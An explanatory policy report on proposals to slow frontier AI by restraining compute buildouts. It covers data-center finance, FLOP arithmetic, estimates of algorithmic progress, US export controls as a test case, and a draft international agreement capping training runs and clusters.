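# Proposals to slow frontier AI by restraining compute buildouts

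## What is the compute buildout, and where could it be restrained?

Compute is the computing power that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. Specialized chips supply most of it, and the largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of them. The compute buildout is the rapid construction of data centers and the purchase of chips to fill them, which sped up sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some people fear that frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, is advancing faster than society can adapt or researchers can make it safe. They propose to slow it through compute restraint, which includes any rule, tax or agreement that limits how much computing capacity companies build or what they may do with it.

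Proposals to slow AI target compute partly because it is easier to measure than data and methods, the other ingredients of AI. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that nobody can train a model without compute, that a developer can estimate the amount in advance, and that others can verify it afterwards. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, although the discovery of better methods, known as algorithmic progress, keeps reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

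### From finance to model

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the buildout. According to *AI data centers*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, the five companies' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Past that point they must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, so the buildout depends more on lenders and investors. US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom.

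Much of that money buys chips, and a few parts of the supply chain limit how fast factories can make them. The March 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* traced the 2025 shortage to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. The four largest chip designers took about 90% of the world's supply of both, but only 12% of its advanced processor output.

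The chips go into data centers, which builders can now take from empty land to operation in under two years. Operators link the chips into clusters, groups connected closely enough to work on a single task. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) described leading clusters of more than 100,000 chips, which contain hardware worth billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. A developer then runs a cluster for weeks or months on one calculation, called a training run, which produces a model.

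Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. Most of it has traditionally been pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a large body of data. The developer then refines the model with further rounds of training, which are usually smaller. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, for customers or inside the company. Each answer takes very little compute, but a popular model serves hundreds of millions of people, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that inference can eventually use far more compute than training did.

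R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses to improve its models: experiments, failed attempts, artificially generated data and the final training runs. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, estimates that final runs use about 10% of R&D compute, a figure based mainly on one company in one year. *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* similarly reports, based on press reports, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs. If the ratio still holds, a rule that covers only the final run would leave about 90% of R&D compute unrestricted.

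### The scale in late 2026

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

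Capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, is growing faster than compute capacity. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), compares that increase with a 2.6-fold rise in compute capacity over the same year. The two rates differ because running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data, and newer chips have improved at this more than at arithmetic. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that two more years of chip production would provide enough capacity to run at least tens of millions of agents on the best current models, and perhaps hundreds of millions.

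At the end of November 2026, the largest known AI data center was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI put it at 1,246 megawatts of IT power, the power available to the computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. These figures change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana. In the same ranking, Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

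Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a limit on total capacity would mostly affect companies that train no frontier models.

### From megawatts to FLOP

Proposals for restraint use different units. Planning authorities and electricity companies use megawatts, chip statistics use H100-equivalents, and laws on AI models use FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. The number of H100-equivalents (H100e) in any mix of chips is the number of Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, that would match its performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this from each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a fast, low-precision form of arithmetic.

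For example, Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2's power at 1,246 megawatts and its chips at 1.475 million H100e, which works out to 845 watts per H100e.

| Step | Assumption | Result for Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to chips | 845 watts of IT power per H100e | 1.475 million H100e |
| Chips to peak speed | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per H100e, in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second |
| Peak to actual speed | 40% utilisation, with stoppages counted in | 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
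| Speed to total | 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the whole site on one run | 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

That is about ten times the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4, which used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As a rule of thumb, one megawatt of IT power yields about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 100 days. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 24 megawatts, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 245. Colossus 2 could finish the larger run in 20 days.

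The assumptions matter, and some could shift the answer by a factor of two:

- **Power.** The method starts from IT power. Where only a facility's total power is known, divide it first by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which would put the result between 3.6 and 7.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
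- **Chips.** The 845 watts reflect one site's hardware. By the same division the New Carlisle site, which uses Amazon's own chips, needs about 1,270 watts per H100e, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 810. An actual H100 comes out near the top of that range: its 700 watts, multiplied by the 1.82 that Epoch AI's *Estimation* allows for the rest of the server, make 1,274.
- **Arithmetic.** Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and half that in 16-bit. Epoch AI believes that major laboratories now widely train in 8-bit formats. A run entirely in 8-bit at the same utilisation would reach about 10²⁸ FLOP.
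- **Use.** Few operators would give a whole site to one run for 100 days. Data centers often carry many jobs at once, or split their capacity between customers. In the other direction, a developer could link several sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* extrapolated from the trends of late 2025 that the largest run in two years might use around 2.5 million H100e, more than any single site has today.

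Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. Together, these rates imply that the leading sites get roughly 40% more compute from each megawatt every year, so a limit written in megawatts would loosen at about that pace unless someone kept revising it.

### Why companies keep building

A company has to order chips and start construction a year or more before it knows what the capacity will be worth. If it orders too much, it can still use the hardware for inference or rent it out for several years, perhaps at a loss. If it orders too little, a rival may train the better model first and take its customers. Leads in this market are short. *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights* reports that the best freely downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less,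 and infers that a company which stops improving its models would struggle to keep its advantage. Ordering too little therefore looks like the worse mistake, and each company's expansion gives the others a reason to expand.

Companies that invested in compute have so far found customers for it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "compute is revenue" (Kelly 2026, *‘Now, compute is revenue’*). Huang has a stake in this claim because Nvidia sells the chips, but more disinterested evidence also points to strong demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's inference capacity more than triples each year and that demand appears to grow much faster. Anthropic, which develops Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A developer that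 held back alone would lose this business to its competitors, so most proposals for restraint aim to bind all the leading companies at once.

### Instruments and layers

felipecalerof sorts the ways to slow AI by crossing three levers (hard caps, taxes and regulation) with four targets: computing infrastructure, R&D, training and deployment. The grid below adds finance as a layer, and lending rules and agreements as instruments.

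| Instrument | Finance | Data centers | Training | R&D | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | – | Ceiling on the capacity of a site, company or country | Ceiling on FLOP per run, or on cluster size | Yearly ceiling on a company's R&D compute | Ceiling on capacity for running models |
| Tax | – | Levy on chips or power capacity | Levy on large runs | Rate that rises with R&D compute | Levy on output, flat or higher for more capable models |
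| Licence | – | Permit to build; a moratorium suspends permits | Approval before a run above a set size | Larger allowance for companies with an approved safety case | Approval before release |
| Lending rule | Limits on loans for AI construction | Indirect, through scarcer money | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Agreement | Joint limit on spending | Joint limit on new capacity | Joint ceiling on runs | Joint ceiling on R&D compute | Joint limits on release |

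Measures at the left of the grid are blunt and slow. A lending rule or a building permit cannot target a future training cluster without also restricting one that will serve a hospital's chatbot, and neither affects chips already in operation. These measures can still have a large effect over time. The world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a complete one-year freeze on additions would leave capacity at about 38% of the level it would otherwise have reached.

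Measures on training and R&D reach frontier developers more directly. A cap on training runs can constrain them as soon as it takes effect. A cap on R&D compute works over a longer period, because it slows the experiments that produce better methods, but enforcing it requires knowing what each chip is used for. felipecalerof concedes that a determined company could report research as inference, and would add a cap on single training runs as a backstop, since a very large run is harder to disguise.

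The choice of policy instrument matters as much as the layer of the buildout it targets. A cap fixes the quantity of compute but leaves the cost to industry uncertain, while a tax fixes the price but leaves the quantity uncertain. felipecalerof therefore prefers caps where harm may arrive suddenly past some level of capability, as with a catastrophic accident, and taxes where harm rises gradually, as with job losses. Licences can resemble either, and a training licence with strict enough conditions works as a cap.

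### Slowing AI as an aim and as a side effect

Only some of these measures are attempts at pacing, the deliberate control of how fast more capable AI arrives. Others have a different aim, most often limiting electricity bills, and would slow AI only as a side effect, if at all. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them*, from a US technology policy think tank, explains that utilities in some regions pay generators a reservation fee based on forecast demand, so household costs can rise before any data center is built. It proposes better market rules and data centers that cut their consumption when the grid is under strain. Either remedy could protect households without slowing the buildout.

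A measure's purpose affects how long it lasts and what counts as success. A county that bans data centers to protect its water or its electricity prices has succeeded if the developer builds in the next county. For someone who wants to slow AI, the ban has then achieved little, because the activity has moved to a place where the restraint does not apply. This movement is called leakage. Regulators may also relax a lending rule meant to protect banks once AI debt looks safe, which is likely to be when companies find it easiest to build.

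## Does less computing capacity slow AI progress?

A developer with more compute can do a larger training run to produce a stronger model, run more experiments to find better methods, or let a finished model work longer on each task. A limit on computing capacity restricts all three. How much this slows progress depends mostly on the experiments, and researchers disagree about whether methods would keep improving if the supply of chips stopped growing.

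### Three routes from compute to capability

The effect of larger training runs is the best measured. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The developers used nearly the same methods for every model in a family, so the differences mostly reflect compute. The paper compared the models by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after a correction for models with a poor balance of size and data. However, two families are a small sample, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

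*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar pattern for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. By its figures, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, regardless of where a developer starts.

Experiments are the second route. OpenAI uses most of its R&D compute for them, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar split for Chinese developers and for the open OLMo 3 models. Experiments take a lot of compute because developers have to test ideas at scale. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

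Using more inference per task also makes models more capable. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Developers now use inference for research as well. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The parameters that Cunningham and colleagues collect imply that, for research work, one copy of a model trained with ten times the compute is roughly equivalent to 10 to 90 copies of the weaker model. This range is only a guide because it comes from two separate studies of older models. It does suggest that a developer short of chips for training could make up part of the loss with inference, but doing so would take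 many of the same scarce chips.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Gains from better methods multiply gains from more hardware. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year earlier. Researchers call the product of computation and efficiency "effective compute".

Published estimates of how fast methods improve differ widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The lowest figure in common use comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models. Scher (2025) got one of the highest by tracking the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used several approaches, which gave different estimates.

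| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | About 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95% interval) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6×; 10× and 20× by other approaches | 2× to 50× across model families |
| Scher (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 16×; 20× as an overall judgement | 2× to 200× (80% interval) |
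| Ho for Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

The intervals are wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and because benchmarks become too easy before anyone can track them for long. Estimates based on a fixed capability can be badly wrong because they rely on so few models. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute, which, taken literally, implies a gain of 5¹², or 244 million times, a year. Statistical models avoid such errors but need strong assumptions. Ho's own 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have inflated the estimated growth rate up to ninefold.

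Ho still thinks growth of several times a year is likely, because different approaches suggest it, and offers the tenfold figure as a personal best guess. Any fixed ceiling on FLOP permits more capable models each year as methods improve, unless the ceiling also slows that improvement.

### Do better methods need more compute?

Most of these estimates are based on the assumption that better methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and removed recent improvements one at a time, measuring how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch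 from the LSTM, an older design, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

That is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolated to the largest compute budgets of 2023, the trend accounts for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The size of both improvements depended on the amount of compute.

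On this reading, much of what looked like a steady flow of new methods was a few old ones applied to ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. They add that limits could keep researchers from discovering methods whose advantage appears only at large scale.

However, the experiments were tiny. Ho points out that they used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored attempts at tasks and has driven much of the recent progress.

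Better data is the main rival explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired a typical model design from each year from 2019 to 2025 with a typical public dataset from each of those years, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Moving from the oldest data to the newest had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, while moving from the oldest design to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Changing both was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.57 each year, about half of the lowest estimate in the table.

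This result gives reasons both to doubt and to expect that restraining compute would slow AI progress. Researchers can test a better dataset on small models, so progress in data might continue under a tight limit. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also think work on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable at all. A limit would remove much of the reason for that work.

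The level at which compute is capped also matters if the gains from new methods depend on scale. Most estimates assume the gains are the same at every scale, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that developers with larger compute budgets may gain far more. If so, a freeze at the scale of today's largest training runs would leave more room for progress than a similar freeze in 2020 would have.

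### Can researchers replace compute?

Suppose that new methods do depend on experiments. A developer with fewer chips might still hire more people, who would choose experiments better and waste fewer of them. Whitfill and colleagues adapt a standard economic model of invention to this problem:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of current methods, and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate, and λ measures how strongly discovery responds to more experiments. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. This version leaves out research labour, but a version in the appendix includes it, with a weight of α for labour and 1 − α for compute.

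Nobody has measured these weights well. Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how developers' spending responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute. If companies shift readily towards whichever becomes cheaper, one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. They suggest randomly varying how much staff and compute research teams get or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

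Budget shares give a cruder estimate. If a company minimizes its costs, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which output falls when the company loses 1% of that input. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute makes up the rest, losing 1% of it lowers research effort by about 0.67%. This rule holds only for small changes. If a laboratory lost most of its chips, its research would probably slow more than the rule predicts, because its staff couldn't test their ideas.

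AI systems are a newer source of research labour, and they improve without new hires. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own development while human staff and compute stayed fixed, which is close to the situation a freeze would create. In their calibration, this would happen only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

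That 15% assumes that methods improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, as Ho estimates, and nothing else changes, the same formula gives about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. However, research inputs may also have grown faster than the calibration assumes, in which case each unit of effort achieved less and the loop would be harder to sustain. Ho also argues that such models count gains from larger training runs as gains from research effort. Ho leans towards thinking compute is a strong bottleneck, but does not rule out an explosion of progress from software alone.

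### A freeze on hardware, worked through

Suppose the hardware available to developers grows 2.5-fold a year, based on the growth in chip sales since 2024, and methods improve threefold a year. Because the two factors multiply, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and their contributions to the growth rate add as logarithms. If hardware then stops growing and methods advance independently of it, the share of the growth rate that remains is ln 3 ÷ (ln 2.5 + ln 3), or 55%.

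| Yearly growth in effective compute | Methods improving 3-fold | Methods improving 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | 7.5-fold | 25-fold |
| After it, if methods are independent of hardware | 3-fold (55% of the growth rate remains) | 10-fold (72%) |
| After it, if labour has a weight of one third and staff keep growing 2.5-fold a year (long run) | 1.4-fold (18%) | 2.2-fold (24%) |
| After it, if methods depend wholly on hardware: pace one year on | 1.8-fold (28%) | 3.3-fold (37%) |
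| The same, in the long run | Growth rate falls towards zero | Growth rate falls towards zero |

Even if methods depend wholly on hardware, they would keep improving after a freeze because existing chips would continue to run experiments. Progress would slow gradually as each discovery made the next one harder to find. The one-year figures assume that doubling the number of experiments doubles the rate of discovery (λ = 1). Under that assumption, methods improve at about 52% of their original rate after one year and 35% after two. Because the slowdown takes time, a short freeze would lose much of its effect.

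In the second row, a freeze appears less effective when methods improve faster, because hardware accounted for less of the growth. In the last row, the rate of improvement makes no difference. If methods need hardware growth to keep improving, a long enough freeze stops all growth, whether methods had been improving threefold or tenfold.

The example also assumes that freezing the world's supply of chips would freeze the leading laboratories' supply. Those laboratories probably use less than half of all AI compute, so they could take capacity from other uses. Google already does this. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview reported by 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈* that frontier development must have enough compute and that the cloud business gives up short-term revenue to provide it. A laboratory that doubled its compute this way would regain about nine months of growth at the 2.5-fold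 annual rate, but it could hardly keep doubling by the same means.

### Forecasts if compute growth slows

Compute growth could slow even without a policy to restrain it, since money or electricity may run short first. Whitfill and colleagues forecast how such a slowdown would affect time horizons. They argue that the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025. In their model, the two growth rates are therefore proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the horizon.

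They then applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend would suggest. The second delay is longer because more of the progress required falls in the period of slower growth. The main model leaves out research labour, so these results assume that AI researchers cannot make up for missing chips.

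The forecast's dates are already outdated. It started from a horizon that doubled every seven months, but METR, which devised the measure, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon's annual growth has therefore risen from roughly 3.3-fold to tenfold. Under the proportional rule, the leading developers' R&D compute would also have to be growing about tenfold a year, yet growth in worldwide chip sales has slowed. These developers may have expanded their compute much faster than the world as a whole, or the mismatch may arise because METR's newer tasks differ from the old ones. If neither explains it, something besides compute has sped up progress, and the rule overstates how much a limit on compute would slow it.

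### US export controls as a test

The closest thing to an experiment is the US restriction on sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, in place since October 2022. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes its purpose as keeping the chips needed for massive training runs away from US adversaries. If less computing capacity slows AI progress, Chinese models should trail American ones.

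The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, according to Epoch AI's figures for chips since 2022. The gap between the biggest sites is wider. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The lag in models is shorter than one might expect from those numbers. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In cybersecurity, the gap between downloadable and closed models is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

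In the worked example, a developer with a seventh of its rivals' compute and equally good methods would be about 12 months behind if effective compute grew 7.5-fold a year, and about seven months behind if it grew 25-fold. The cybersecurity gap roughly matches the seven-month estimate, while the three-month gap is shorter than both estimates.

Several things besides compute affect the comparison:

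- **Distillation.** A developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the smaller model kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the compute. This may help to explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months. But distillation mainly helps a follower to catch up, and it cannot by itself carry a developer past the best existing model.
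- **Smuggling and stockpiles.** Some restricted chips reach China anyway. Nvidia's Jensen Huang now believes that smuggling occurs, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). Chips that companies bought before a rule took effect also keep working for years.
- **Incentives for efficiency.** Scarcity gives engineers a reason to economise. Pichai, who is not short of chips by Chinese standards, told the same interviewer that some constraint is good for researchers because it pushes them towards more efficient algorithms, such as ones that need less memory.
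- **What the lag measures.** The comparison covers models on public sale, and the leading American laboratories hold stronger ones back. Access to chips is also not the only thing that decides a model's rank. Raschka puts the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the frontier, further back than Kimi, although no export control applies to Amazon.

Distillation and smuggling weaken export controls on China more than they would weaken a worldwide limit. Under a worldwide limit, there would be no unrestrained leader to copy from, and smugglers would have fewer places to buy chips. Any limit, however, would encourage developers to find more efficient methods. China's record therefore shows that a country can have far less compute and still be only a short way behind someone else's frontier. It is much weaker evidence about how fast the frontier would move if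 everyone faced the same deficit.

### Is scaling still the main driver?

Some researchers think scale matters less than it once did. In January 2025 Caputo collected reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs. One explanation was a shortage of text. An estimate put the world's usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens, the word fragments models train on, and leading models already used about 15 trillion. Progress also seemed to be moving to reasoning done while a model is in use, which scaling laws based on training compute would not capture. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research from 2026 onwards. In 2026 Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without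 much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason.

These observations weaken the case for a cap that covers only pre-training. They matter less for limits on total compute, because reasoning, reinforcement learning and experiments all run on the same chips. If research needs large experiments, an age of research could even make a limit on R&D compute more effective.

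Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the best recent evidence that scale still matters. The model scored 53 on a composite index of benchmarks, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score on its own capability index to more compute and organisational investment rather than to automated research, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, although AI now automates some parts of the work.

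The account combines compute with organisational changes, so it does not isolate the effect of a larger training run. Google also has an interest in showing that its heavy spending on data centers pays off. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, wrote in August that Google had begun pre-training Gemini 4 in late July on its largest compute budget yet, but Argon came out so soon afterwards that it may have come from an earlier run. Argon also uses a lot of inference compute. Artificial Analysis counted an average of 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

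Google DeepMind's emphasis has since shifted. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains. That help also takes compute, but for inference, which a cap on training runs would not limit.

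## How would a hard cap on training runs or clusters work?

A hard cap bans any training run, cluster or national data center buildout above a fixed size. Proposals would have governments set the limit in total FLOP per run, in chips or FLOP per second per cluster, or in gigawatts. The unit largely determines what a developer could still do under the cap.

### What each unit catches

A cap on total FLOP applies to the whole computation that produces a model, regardless of how many chips run it or for how long. Total FLOP tracks capability more closely than the other units, but someone has to decide which computations count as part of a run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers could get around FLOP thresholds by using distillation, fine-tuning an existing model, or spreading a run across sites that report separately. The cap also doesn't restrict smaller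 experiments, which use most R&D compute.

A cap on clusters limits hardware, and inspectors can count chips before anyone switches them on. To check a training run's total FLOP, they need records of what the chips did. But a small cluster can reach a large total if it runs for long enough, so a cluster cap slows big training runs without strictly forbidding them. It also restricts large clusters that only run finished models.

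A cap in gigawatts covers all of a country's data centers, and large sites are hard to hide. But it is the least targeted kind of cap, because it limits all uses of compute alike. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, one gigawatt of IT power yields about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which a company could use for four enormous training runs, thousands of small ones, or answering customers' queries.

| Unit | Catches | Misses |
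|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP per run | Large runs, however long they take | Small experiments, distillation, inference |
| Chips or FLOP per second per cluster | Large machines, before anyone uses them | Long runs on small clusters, covert links between clusters |
| Gigawatts per country | New sites, whatever their purpose | The use of existing and permitted sites, gains from better chips |

### A draft agreement, step by step

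The most detailed draft of a cap limits both training runs and clusters. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that has long warned about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

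The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. A technical body can demand copies of the model during training and order a pause. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

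These limits are far below current practice. The ban starts at one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

The draft also limits any cluster outside a monitored facility to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in different places count as one cluster if their owner networks them to work together. A separate limit of 1,280 gigabytes on the chips' total memory makes it harder to train large models on a collection of slower chips.

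Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would then update a register of the chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. If inspectors could not determine what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. New chips would be tracked from the factory to a declared site. The coalition could also limit yearly chip production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave.

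Besides limiting hardware, the draft restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

The director of the technical body could change the thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if delay would pose a security risk. After 30 days, the change would lapse unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus would protect against pressure to relax the rules, but it would also allow either country to block a stricter limit.

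### How long would 16 chips take?

The limit on clusters is meant to make a banned run impractically slow on unmonitored hardware. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 performs nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and that training achieves half of this peak. A cluster of 16 chips would then deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. It would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and 730 days to reach the banned 10²⁴. The limit on further training of existing models is easier to break, because the same cluster would reach that limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days.

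If training methods become ten times as efficient, the cluster still needs two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but a model that used to take 10²⁴ operations now takes only 10²³. The table shows how long 16 H100s would need to match the results of three runs that used the original methods.

| Run to match | Original methods | 10 times better | 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the banned size | 2 years | 73 days | 7 days |
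| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 | 8 years | 292 days | 29 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 4 | 1,000 years | 100 years | 10 years |

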